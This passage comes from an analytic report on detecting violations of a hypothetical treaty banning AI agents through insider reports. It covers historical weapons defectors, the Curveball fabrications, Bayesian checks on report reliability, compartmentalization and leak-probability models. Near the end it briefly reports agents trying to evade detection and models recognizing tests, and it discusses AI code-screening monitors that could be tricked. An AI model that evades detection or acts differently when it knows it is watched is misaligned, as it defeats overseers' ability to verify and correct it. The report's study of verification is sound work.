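It is hard to judge how much the defectors contributed to the program's decline. Alibek told PBS Frontline that Western pressure in 1989 was the starting point for dismantling it, but the Soviet Union was also running out of money and then collapsed. Western governments also limited the pressure by keeping Pasechnik's defection quiet until after the collapse, in part because they feared that a public quarrel would weaken Gorbachev and endanger other arms-control talks. Alibek and Handelman write that this restraint gave Biopreparat two more years to develop new weapons.

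### Taiwan and Iraq

Chang Hsien-yi was an army colonel and deputy director of the institute at the center of Taiwan's nuclear program. Taiwan had begun looking into nuclear weapons after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The United States had known since at least 1974 that Taiwan, its ally, was keeping open the option of building a bomb, and had already forced it to abandon some of the work. The CIA recruited Chang as a spy before he defected, and moved him to the United States in January 1988. He has said he thought a bomb would endanger Taiwan. President Ronald Reagan's administration used his information to insist that Taiwan end the program, and Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor the same year.

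Chang's evidence had a quick effect because it went to the United States, which Taiwan depended on for weapons and protection. Taiwan's program also relied on a few facilities that American officials already knew about. Britain and the United States had no comparable leverage over the Soviet Union.

Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons industries. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 after a feud within the ruling family. UN inspectors had been working in Iraq for four years, under terms set after the 1991 Gulf War. They had discovered that Iraq had imported tons of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Faced with this evidence, Iraq had admitted in July 1995 that it had produced germs for weapons, but denied having loaded them into weapons.

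Within two weeks of Kamel's flight, the Iraqi government admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that in 1990 it had begun a rushed attempt to build a nuclear weapon. Officials blamed Kamel for hiding all this and led inspectors to his chicken farm, where they found boxes holding more than half a million pages of documents. UN officials interviewed Kamel in Jordan only after these disclosures. The Iraqi government could not know what he would say, and it apparently preferred to confess first.

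Without the import records from the inspectors' earlier work, Iraq would have had less to explain and could more easily have called Kamel a liar. Kamel also told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. This claim received much less attention, although searches after the American-led invasion in 2003 largely confirmed it. He returned to Iraq in February 1996, and members of his clan killed him within days.

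| | Pasechnik, Soviet Union, 1989 | Alibek, Russia, 1992 | Chang, Taiwan, 1988 | Kamel, Iraq, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Institute director | Colonel; second in command of Biopreparat | Colonel; deputy director of the nuclear institute | Lieutenant general; former head of weapons industries |
| What he could see | His institute and some of headquarters' plans; little of production | Research, tests and production across Biopreparat | The main nuclear institute, from near the top | All of Iraq's banned weapons programs |
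| Years from start to disclosure | About 18 | About 21 | Up to 24; he informed the CIA before leaving | About 10 for the biological program |
| Motive | Disgust; perhaps career worries | Discovery that the US had no program | Belief that a bomb would endanger Taiwan | Family feud |
| Corroboration | Earlier intelligence, site visits, Soviet files, Russia's declaration | Strong for his own work, weaker for what he heard from others | Earlier US intelligence | Import records and Iraqi documents |
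| Consequence | Private protests and visits; the program continued | A fuller picture; military sites stayed closed | Program ended within the year | New admissions and documents |

The Soviet figures count from the order of 1971, and the Iraqi figure from the revival of biological weapons work in the mid-1980s.

### Why these cases cannot show how often secrets get out

In each case disclosure came at least a decade after the work began. Alibek and Handelman write that no scientist or technician had defected from Biopreparat in the fifteen years before Pasechnik did, despite its thousands of employees. Fear must be part of the reason, but comfort is too. Pasechnik remembered colleagues who said that the job paid well and that they had no reason to change it.

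All four men held senior posts, which gave them a broad view of the work. Pasechnik's seniority also allowed him to visit a factory in Paris, and that trip made his escape possible. A laboratory technician in Leningrad would have known less and could hardly have asked for such a trip. A government that has learned from these cases could keep its most knowledgeable people at home, and fewer people like Pasechnik would then be able to defect.

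The four cases are also all successes, in that the defectors told the truth on the main points and foreign governments believed them. Other defectors have made up weapons programs. Some insiders, such as Mordechai Vanunu in Israel and Vil Mirzayanov in Russia, went to the press and ended up in prison. Most importantly, four defections cannot show what share of secret programs insiders reveal, because nobody knows how many programs stayed hidden.

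The Soviet program gives some idea of what can stay hidden. Western intelligence agencies knew very little about it in its early decades. According to Zilinskas, much of the early information came from Soviet prisoners whom German officers questioned during the Second World War, and some of it was wrong. Later disclosures came almost entirely from people in Biopreparat, the program's civilian half. The military officers and officials who ran the program have only denied that it existed or that it was offensive. As late as 2016, three of the Ministry of Defense's biological institutes remained closed to outsiders, and Zilinskas could not tell whether scientists there were still developing weapons.

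## Why was some defector testimony false, and how can a report be checked?

Governments have also believed defectors who were wrong. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi asylum seeker whom US intelligence called Curveball, claimed that Iraq was fitting out trucks as mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American intelligence analysts came to accept his claim between 2000 and 2003, and it became part of the public case for invading Iraq. He later admitted that he had made it up.

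### How Curveball's story reached the United Nations

Curveball, a chemical engineer, flew to Munich in November 1999. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, he first told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. He changed his story at a refugee center, saying he had led a team that equipped trucks to grow germs and had helped assemble one at Djerf al-Nadaf, a group of warehouses near Baghdad. He also named other sites, but knew of them only from hearsay.

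Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. It would not let Americans interview him, saying that he hated them and spoke no English. The BND summarized the interviews in German, and a team from the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) translated the summaries into English and condensed them again. Almost 100 reports reached American analysts this way. DIA's human intelligence branch never tried to vet him. One of its officials later told the presidential commission investigating the failure that the branch was only a "conduit". The commission's account, *Case Study: Iraq* (Robb-Silberman Commission, 2005), treats that attitude as a major error.

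Warnings about Curveball began in May 2000, when the BND let an American doctor, posing as a German, test his blood for signs of exposure from a germ accident he had described. The test was inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a terrible hangover. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route the trucks supposedly used. CIA analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive satellites. In the autumn of 2002 a BND officer told a senior CIA official over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this if asked.

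The CIA's operations officers, who handle human sources, grew skeptical of Curveball, but its weapons analysts did not. At one meeting the chief analyst on the case said she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and an operations officer shouted back that Curveball had got them there too.

The analysts prevailed. The US estimate issued in October 2002 stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, whereas earlier estimates had stated only that it could have them. The new estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile laboratories, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on them and each of the other sources had supplied one. On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that an eyewitness had been present when an accident killed 12 technicians. BND officers told the Los Angeles Times that Curveball had only heard rumors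 of an accident.

Powell had spent days removing doubtful material from the speech, but nobody told him about the doubts about Curveball. The official who had heard the German warning told the Robb-Silberman Commission that he had passed it to the CIA's deputy director and had mentioned it to the director the night before the speech. The deputy did not remember receiving the warning, and the director denied hearing it.

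Three days after the speech, UN inspectors searched Djerf al-Nadaf. A solid wall blocked the route, the warehouse had no doors where Curveball had described them, and samples showed no trace of germs. The United States still invaded in March. Investigators then found that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed to have started working on the trucks, and that he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The BND did not let the CIA question him until March 2004, and the CIA withdrew his reports that May. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had lied, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster.

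### What the Iraqi National Congress contributed

The Iraqi National Congress (INC), an alliance of exiles led by Ahmad Chalabi, wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein and introduced defectors to American officials and journalists. One of them, a former major, reported that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile germ laboratories, which seemed to confirm Curveball's story. By May 2002 DIA had concluded that he was a fabricator and issued a notice warning other agencies, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts began using the report again in July, and it contributed to the October estimate and to Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended the meetings to prepare the speech but did not realize that the material came from the major.

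A second INC source described a new nuclear facility. According to Kerr's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*, the CIA and DIA came to believe he had never visited it.

The reviews disagree about how much harm these sources did. The Robb-Silberman Commission called their effect on the overall assessments "negligible" and found no link between the INC and Curveball's claims. Opinion is divided on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Use by the Intelligence Community of Information Provided* (2006). In *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report*, Rockefeller (2006), the committee's senior Democrat, told the Senate the committee had concluded that the INC used defectors to feed the United States false information. Orton (2019), who is sympathetic to the INC, stresses in *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* the committee's evidence that much INC information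 was accurate, especially on Iraq's security services.

Both can be right, because an exile group may know a great deal about the secret police and still pass on made-up claims about weapons, the subject most likely to bring an invasion. "Negligible" also describes only the information that went through the intelligence agencies. Kerr notes that the INC named officials in the Pentagon and the vice president's office as recipients of its information, and the Senate report did not examine what those officials received directly.

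### Why the reports were wrong

Curveball's most likely motive for lying was asylum. He largely stopped cooperating in 2001, after Germany let him stay. If he had wanted to bring down Saddam's regime, as he said in 2011, he would have had good reason to keep talking. Other sources lie for money, or because they fear that their handlers will drop them once they lose access to secrets.

Political sponsors can distort an initially truthful story. Rampton summarizes the diaries of Muhammad al-Zubaidi, a former INC field leader who recorded what defectors first told him. The defectors spoke precisely about matters such as missile stocks, but did not at first make some of their most provocative claims about weapons production. If the diaries are accurate, the earliest record of a source's account is especially valuable, because a sponsor may have supplied claims that appear only in later versions.

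An honest insider can also mislead by guessing about work outside their compartment. One INC source knew a lot about Iraq's military buildings but told his questioners he was unsure which ones had to do with banned weapons. Orton describes how analysts' extrapolations then circulated as if he had said them. The same could easily happen with AI. An engineer who knows that a secretive team has taken over 5,000 chips might guess that it is training an agent, and by the third summary the guess might read like an observation. Questioners can limit the damage by recording separately what a person saw, heard and inferred.

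Questioners can also introduce errors. UN inspectors had speculated about mobile germ factories since 1992, and once stopped a truck in Baghdad that turned out to contain ice cream. Curveball's story fitted what Western experts already suspected. After the invasion, officials showed him photographs of two captured trailers, which were for making hydrogen, and he said that some components resembled ones he had worked with. A better test would have mixed those photographs with pictures of unrelated equipment, as the police do with suspects in a lineup. There is no evidence that the BND coached Curveball, but a former DIA official who had helped question about 50 Iraqi émigrés in Germany said they were "adept at feeding us what we wanted to hear".

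Finally, several reports can share one origin. The New York Times reported that it was standard practice not to mention the INC in intelligence reports on defectors the group had introduced. A reader could not tell that two defectors had the same sponsor. In another case, an INC source gave his questioners a second man's telephone number and told them the man would confirm his story. Even the Germans were misled about Curveball, because American colleagues kept assuring them that three or four other sources supported him.

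### The opposite mistake

Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the Soviet security service, the KGB, defected to the United States in February 1964, less than three months after President Kennedy was assassinated. He said he had seen the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. This claim was convenient for the Soviet government, and an earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned the CIA to expect false defectors. Nosenko further damaged his credibility by exaggerating his rank and inventing a telegram that he said ordered him home.

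The CIA confined him without trial for more than three years, much of that time in a windowless concrete cell. He never confessed to being a plant. An internal review cleared him in 1968, and the CIA later employed him as a consultant. Some officers who had handled his case never accepted the review's conclusion.

Nosenko had lied about himself but apparently told the truth about what mattered, so one lie does not prove that the rest of a source's account is false. His interrogators had adopted a theory that almost nothing could disprove. They could take his mistakes as evidence that he was a plant, and his accurate leads as bait to win their trust. Analysts made the same error in Curveball's favor when they decided to believe him and then explained away the wall that contradicted his account.

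Another factor was that analysts who had underestimated Iraq's biological weapons program before Hussein Kamel's defection were afraid of doing so again.

### How much should one report change a Verifier's mind?

Suppose that 2 percent of countries under a tool-only treaty have a hidden agent project. If a country has one, there is a 30 percent chance that someone reports it. If it doesn't, there is a 1 percent chance that someone reports one anyway, through malice or misunderstanding. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

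Among 10,000 such countries, 200 would have a project, and 60 of those would produce a report. Another 98 reports would come from the 9,800 countries without a project. Of the 158 reports in total, 60 would be true, or about 38 percent. A single report therefore raises the chance of a project from 2 percent to 38 percent. That is enough for a Verifier to justify an investigation, but the accusation is still more likely false than true.

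Suppose a second person reports the same thing independently. Of the 60 real cases, 30 percent, or 18, produce a second report. Of the 98 false ones, 1 percent do, or about one. The chance that the project exists rises from 38 percent to about 95 percent. But if the second report only repeats the first, it would have arrived whether or not the project existed, and the chance stays at 38 percent.

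| What the Verifier has received | Chance of a project if false reports are rare (1%) | Chance of a project if they are more common (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| One report | 38% | 11% |
| Two reports with the same origin | 38% | 11% |
| Two independent reports | 95% | 42% |

The first row shows that silence is weak evidence of compliance, because most projects in this example go unreported. The right-hand column shows why it is important to keep false reports rare.

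Real sources usually fall between independent and identical. Two employees of one company, for example, may have heard the same rumor at lunch. If one false report raised the chance of a second from 1 percent to 20 percent, two reports would raise the Verifier's confidence only to about 48 percent. Checking a report therefore consists largely of finding out where each person got their information.

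### What a Verifier could check

A check is useful only if it would probably give a different result if the report were false. Several of the CIA's checks on Curveball failed this test. Contractors built equipment to his design and it worked, which showed that such a laboratory was possible but not that Iraq had one. Other intelligence confirmed the locations of buildings he had described, but as one CIA officer argued at the time, this proved only that he had been there. The wall was far better evidence, because his story could not be true if the wall was there.

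According to the Robb-Silberman Commission, analysts can judge whether an account is consistent, technically plausible and within what the source could have known. The officers who collect the information should confirm that the source had the access they claim, examine their motives and make sure that no hostile service controls them. For an AI researcher, these checks could begin with employment records and a technical interview. Such an interview exposed one INC source, supposedly trained in nuclear engineering, who described reactors that do not exist. He kept leaving for the bathroom and coming back with new facts, and on one visit appeared to be reading notes. Polygraph tests are less dependable, and Orton notes that the INC's former major passed one.

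Reports about AI work could include details that a Verifier can compare with other evidence:

| What the insider supplies | How a Verifier could check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The location of an undeclared data center | Satellite images, electricity records, a visit | The site may be real but its purpose lawful |
| The dates on which chips left a declared project, and how many | The Prover's own declarations and measurements of power use | The chips may have gone to other secret but lawful work |
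| Logs from training runs | Matching the recorded times against network or power data | Someone may have forged the logs to fit data they had seen |
| Code | Running it, and searching the Prover's machines for the same files | It may come from an abandoned experiment |

The second row is especially promising because an outsider inventing a story would not know what the Prover had declared to the Verifier, or how much power a particular cluster had drawn on a given night. If an employee's account explains an odd gap in those records, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The first row is closest to Curveball's evidence, as he also named real buildings.

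### Forged documents

Forging documents used to take skill that forgers often lacked. Papers that supposedly recorded a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq contained misspellings, wrong official titles and a meeting dated "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency quickly recognized them as fakes. The CIA had received copies in October 2002 but did not examine them properly for months, and it eventually recalled three reports based on them.

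A language model could correct mistakes that might expose a fabricated report, such as a wrong day of the week. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, warns that a fabricator can now give a model the names of colleagues, an organization chart and some earlier reports, and get back plausible new intelligence. A fabricator who runs the model on their own computer leaves no record with an AI company. Convincing photographs and documents once usually required an intelligence service's help, but anyone can now generate them. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, argues about what is possible and doesn't count cases. He notes that the fakes and the methods of detecting them are both improving.

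Training logs and code should be even easier to fake, since both are plain text that language models write well. A Verifier can therefore learn little from how authentic a leaked file looks. It has to compare the file with something the forger could not see or alter, such as sealed records that the Prover deposited earlier. Easy forgery also helps a guilty Prover, who can dismiss a real leak as a fake.

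### Should a Verifier ignore anonymous reports?

The arithmetic above gives one reason to follow Rotblat's rule of ignoring anonymous reports. A Verifier cannot tell whether two anonymous messages came from two people or one.

However, people who report may have strong reasons to stay anonymous. In January 2003, CIA officers warned that the family Curveball had left in Iraq would be killed if his identity came out. An honest source in his position would have faced the same danger. An AI researcher who reports on a secret state project may also have relatives within the government's reach.

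One compromise is for reporters to give their names to the Verifier alone. But the Curveball case shows the risk of letting a single agency control a source. The BND kept him hidden even from its allies and, according to the National Security Archive, refused to give the CIA the original transcripts of his interviews. An international authority could reduce this risk by letting a second team question the source under the same protection, and by telling other governments which reports come from the same source.

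Some people will not trust even the Verifier with their names, but it can still check some of what they report. Inspectors could have checked the wall at Djerf al-Nadaf without knowing who Curveball was. Similarly, the Verifier could follow up an anonymous message that names a building, a date or a number of chips. It would treat multiple unsigned messages as a single report until it found evidence that they came from different people.

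## How much would one worker know, and how many would have to stay silent?

Insiders can report only what they know, so the organizers of a secret project try to limit what workers learn. They can compartmentalize the project, dividing it so that each worker learns only what their own task requires. They can also give workers a cover story, a false but plausible account of what the project is for. Both methods reduce the number of people who have to stay silent, which can be far smaller than the project's workforce.

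### How the Manhattan Project kept its workers ignorant

The American project to build the atomic bomb employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Workers constantly quit or lost their jobs, so the total number who worked on it was much higher. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates that total at about half a million by August 1945, or one American in 250.

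Most Manhattan Project workers had little to tell. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, and their supervisors told them only what their jobs required. Leading scientists wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was a bomb. Shapin's *Loose Talk* notes that even among the elite scientists, many had only restricted knowledge of the bomb's design and fuel. The history *The Manhattan Project* reports that many employees learned what they had been working on when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

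Compartments also hinder research. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, wanted its scientists to discuss their problems at a weekly meeting. General Leslie Groves, who headed the whole project, complained that they talked too much about work elsewhere. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes their compromise, which let scientists attend but not technicians. Two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were spying for the Soviet Union, and neither knew about the other.

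The project leaked in smaller ways too. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites the official history's count of more than 1,500 cases of loose talk and other leaks that security officers investigated from September 1943 on. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, and some were not leaks at all. When several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, investigators traced their sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

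Ord (2022) estimates that the atomic bomb took around 220,000 person-years of labor. Dividing the number of leak investigations by that total gives roughly seven a year for every 1,000 workers. Yet the news of Hiroshima stunned the world. Presumably most of the talk consisted of fragments, and most listeners had no reason to piece them together.

Ord recounts that the Soviet government realized in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started disappearing from the journals. Rotblat later wanted to use his register of scientists to detect the same sign. A Verifier, like the Soviet government, would know what it was looking for and could use a fragment of information that meant nothing to a neighbor.

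### Layers of cover in Biopreparat

Biopreparat, the civilian half of the Soviet biological weapons program, had one cover story for outsiders and different ones for many of its own staff. Even Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its main institutes, had to work out the purpose of the work for himself.

A good cover story protects a secret better than silence does. Workers who believe one have less reason to wonder what they are working on than workers who receive no explanation, who know that something is missing and may try to guess it. They would also repeat the story sincerely to an inspector, so a lie detector would not help.

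Cover stories are most convincing when the real project closely resembles a lawful one. Biopreparat's fermenters could have been making drugs. The managers of a covert agent project could tell engineers that they were improving a tool, or building a few agents only to test defenses against them.

### Compartments in AI companies

AI companies have lawful reasons to divide up their work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how developers could protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A company can keep a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, on a few secured servers. Insights are harder to contain because they exist in code, documents and people's memories, and some are compact enough to leak in a conversation. The report therefore makes compartmentalization its central principle.

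It sets out five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable adversary. Compartments become stricter from the second level upward, partly to reduce "the number of individuals with complete knowledge". At the third level, a company formally classifies its data, segments its network and runs an insider-threat program. At the top two levels, staff may have to work in isolated facilities, pass government-standard vetting and accept limits on travel and communication.

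These levels are benchmarks and do not describe how strictly any company separates its projects today. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers might already take the measures at the lower levels. They expect the top two levels to slow research considerably and perhaps to require government help, which a covert project run by a state would have from the start.

Security measures that keep out spies also leave fewer potential witnesses. Engineers at an honest company that followed this advice could not open other teams' code and would be used to not asking what those teams were doing, so a dishonest company would look much the same to its staff. A Verifier could therefore conclude little from a report that a team was working in secret, unless the report also gave some detail about the work.

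### Who would know about which violation?

The number of potential witnesses also depends on how a Prover breaks the rule. Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about three kinds of violation:

| Employees | A declared project is not what the Prover says it is | Secret work on a known cluster | A hidden data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers on the project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
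| Officials and managers who order or coordinate it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specialists who defeat the monitoring devices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff who design, set up or manage the cluster | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Builders, maintenance workers and guards | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Suppliers of chips, energy and equipment | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

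A hidden data center has by far the most witnesses, and a mislabeled project has the fewest. This is a problem for a tool-only rule, because mislabeling may be the easiest way to break it. A developer could train an agent on a declared cluster and describe it as a tool. Guards, suppliers and accountants would see the same things they would see if the description were true.

Some of the specialists in the third row belong to a very small profession. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students. The academic said that only a handful of groups were very good at attacking hardware, and that they knew one another. A Verifier might be able to identify most of the leading people and give each of them a chance to report. Hiding a site can also create extra witnesses. Satellites could not see an underwater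 data center, but few companies have built one, and their staff would learn of the project.

Neighbors and electricity workers might also notice a large data center being built, and the power company would know how much electricity it used. An electrician could report that an undeclared site existed, which would be very useful, but could not tell from the site's power use whether it was training an agent or a tool.

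Neighbors of a secret site sometimes know what happens inside it. Ord tells how the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his first visit to the Soviet bomb laboratory in Moscow and asked some children for directions. One replied that it was over the fence, "where they're making the atomic bomb". The child had presumably heard this from adults, and the adults from somebody who worked there. Societal verification can use such rumors, but the Verifier would have to trace them back to an insider before relying on them.

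### Putting fragments together

Compartments offer less protection against a Verifier who can compare what different people know. An employee who is unaware of any violation may still know something that contradicts the Prover's declarations. Baker and colleagues suggest a way to bring such contradictions to light without exposing trade secrets:

1. The Prover loads its declarations onto a single computer. They might include training code and a breakdown of how much computing each project received.
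2. An employee reads the parts that relate to their own work. Representatives of the Prover and the Verifier supervise, but neither can see the screen.
3. The Verifier copies only a cryptographic hash from the computer. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, so it confirms that employees are seeing the same declarations that the Prover made elsewhere.

An engineer might notice that the declared code leaves out a component they wrote, even without knowing what the component was for. The procedure needs the Prover's cooperation, and it fails if everyone who could notice a contradiction is a loyal accomplice. A careful violator would design the compartments so that only loyal accomplices could notice one.

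### How likely is it that someone talks?

Suppose that N people know about a violation, and that each has the same small chance p of disclosing it in any given year. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. If people act independently, all N of them stay silent for t years with probability (1 − p)^(N·t). So:

chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − (1 − p)^(N·t)

A realistic value for p is hard to find. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates p from three American secrets that came out, using the number of people involved and the years until exposure. It assumes that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by then. Its formula differs slightly from the one above but gives almost the same results for groups of a few hundred.

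| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM program of internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic testing at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings, so he chose the lowest estimate to give them the best possible chance. Even with that estimate, a hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would almost certainly have come out within four years.

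The same estimate is much less reassuring for a covert AI project. If 500 people know about the project and it lasts two years, the chance of disclosure is about 0.4 percent. Grimes's figures imply that 500 people could keep a secret for 25 years before the chance of exposure reached 5 percent. For a 50 percent chance within two years, p, the yearly chance that any one person exposes the secret, would have to be about 690 in a million, which is about 170 times his lowest estimate and nearly three times his highest.

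Biopreparat is a rough comparison. It had 25,000 employees in the 1980s, and no scientist or technician had defected in the fifteen years before Pasechnik did. That makes up to 375,000 person-years, from which Grimes's method gives a p of about 2 in a million, counting everyone on the payroll. If only one employee in ten understood that the purpose was weapons, p was about 18 in a million among those who had something to disclose.

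Real AI projects have involved numbers similar to the 500 in the example. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers credited on three models from 2023 and 2024 and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The developers did not define a contributor in the same way, and the lists probably leave out people such as data-center staff. GPT-4's list names only 85 "core" contributors. The next table shows the chance of at least one disclosure in two years for a small team, a project of 500 and one as large as Gemini:

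| Value of p | 20 people know | 500 people know | 1,254 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million (Biopreparat, all staff) | 0.007% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 4 in a million (Grimes's lowest) | 0.02% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 245 in a million (Grimes's highest) | 1% | 22% | 46% |
| 690 in a million | 3% | 50% | 82% |

The Manhattan Project had seven leak investigations per 1,000 person-years, or 7,000 per million, which is more than 1,600 times Grimes's lowest estimate. The rate is so much higher because Groves's security officers investigated any careless remark that came to their attention, whereas Grimes counted only disclosures that ended a secret. At the wartime rate, a secret project of 500 people would produce about seven such leaks in two years and could easily survive all of them.

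A Verifier might gain most by making better use of small leaks like these. If one in ten reached the Verifier in a form it could recognize, p would be about 700 in a million, enough for roughly a 50 percent chance of detection. But most of Groves's workers were not trying to hide a crime, and people who knew they were breaking a treaty would probably be more careful.

### What is wrong with these estimates

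Grimes admits that his headcounts are too high. His figure for PRISM is the National Security Agency's entire staff, although far fewer people would have known about the program. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) suggests that the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, p was 100 times higher, and a covert AI project known to 500 people would have about a one in three chance of exposure within two years.

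The choice of cases introduces an error in the opposite direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could study only secrets that had come out. An unknown number remain hidden, and including them would lower p. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks his inflated headcounts more than offset it. He may be right, but three cases are too few to show it.

The cases also differ widely. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in scientific journals, so the evidence was undeniable once people paid attention to it. Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM, had to plan meticulously and take enormous personal risks. Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's argument that none of the three men who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, had played no part in the FBI laboratory misconduct he revealed. All three were nevertheless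 insiders at the institutions concerned. If this pattern is general, the person most likely to report a secret project is someone who works near it and happens to learn about it, and compartmentalization is designed to keep such people from learning about it.

Hagen also points out that an insider's confession often fails to convince anyone, so a disclosure does not guarantee detection. Hagen adds that many conspiracies need secrecy only for a limited time. The builders of an agent banned by a treaty might not care about exposure once they had a working system.

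The formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to talk, which is doubtful because people on the same project share managers, beliefs and fears. Suppose that p averages 690 in a million, but that half of all projects have completely loyal staff and the other half have staff who are twice as likely as average to talk. The chance that a 500-person project leaks within two years then falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. Adding people could never raise that chance above 50 percent, because the loyal projects would stay silent at any size. A government that vets and watches its staff is trying to create a loyal project.

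The model also assumes that p stays the same from year to year. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* presents a later version in which the process is still "memoryless", meaning that past events do not affect the chance of a leak. But a frightening accident might persuade several people to speak at once, and the arrest of one reporter might silence the rest. Robbins objects that some secrets become less important to keep over time.

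He also found a mathematical error in the original paper that affected groups whose size changes over time. Grimes (2016) fixed it in *Correction*. The calculations above assume a group of constant size, so the error does not affect them.

### When AI systems do the research

The counts for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini may already be a poor guide to how many people a secret project would need. By mid-2026 the leading companies were working to automate their own engineers' and researchers' jobs. Scher does not estimate how much of the work AI systems had taken over, but expects the balance between human and AI work to shift substantially within several years. Staff numbers alone would not reveal this change, because a company can automate much of its research and still keep its employees. A new covert project could start with very few people.

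Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people are currently relevant to advancing the most capable AI. A secret project would have to recruit from this group, and a Verifier could try to keep track of the people in it. Tracking them would be of little use once AI systems could do the research themselves. A project's organizers could run as many copies of such a system as their chips allowed, and smaller models can run on consumer hardware.

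This would weaken every method that relies on human witnesses. If 20 people could run a covert project, even Grimes's highest estimate would give only a 1 percent chance of disclosure in two years. Scher sees one advantage in that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people.

### Could AI systems report violations?

If AI systems replace human researchers, there might be fewer human witnesses to a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a treaty could require developers to train all automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could remove this behavior or never build it in, but somebody would have to do that and could then report it. The requirement might therefore be useful even if no AI system ever made a report.

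An AI system would be an easier witness to control than an employee. Its operators decide what information it receives. They could give it a cover story, divide the work among many copies and delete the records afterward. They could also run it on computers with no outside connection so that it couldn't send a report, whereas a human engineer can go home and talk to someone.

A Verifier also cannot be confident that training models to report violations would work. Scher finds that training models to refuse forbidden research, like similar methods, still has significant robustness problems. He also notes that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so a model that reported violations in a test might not do so in a real project. In 2026, Bengio described incidents in which agents tried to evade detection. If developers cannot reliably stop an agent from hiding its own misconduct,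 they are unlikely to be able to guarantee that it will report the developers' violations.

False alarms could be an even greater obstacle. If a model wrongly reported a violation once in every million tasks, and law-abiding developers gave it ten million tasks a day, the Verifier would receive ten false reports a day. Waiting for a second report would not make the Verifier more confident, because copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes.

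Scher gives a higher priority to having AI systems check code for the Verifier. Organizations that had declared themselves would have to let an AI system screen all their code. Human inspectors would learn only whether it had found forbidden research, so the organization's other secrets would stay private. Inspectors would still need to check that all the code was reviewed and that nobody had tricked the reviewing model. The method would be of little use against a project the Verifier did not know about, because nobody would submit its code.

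## Could an employee tell agent training from tool training?

Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Soviet weapons institute without knowing that its work broke a treaty. An AI engineer could likewise break a tool-only rule without knowing it, because developers build tools and agents from the same kinds of models in largely the same way.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, a stage called pretraining. The model learns facts, grammar and programming languages this way, and also a good deal about how people plan, since much of the text describes people planning.

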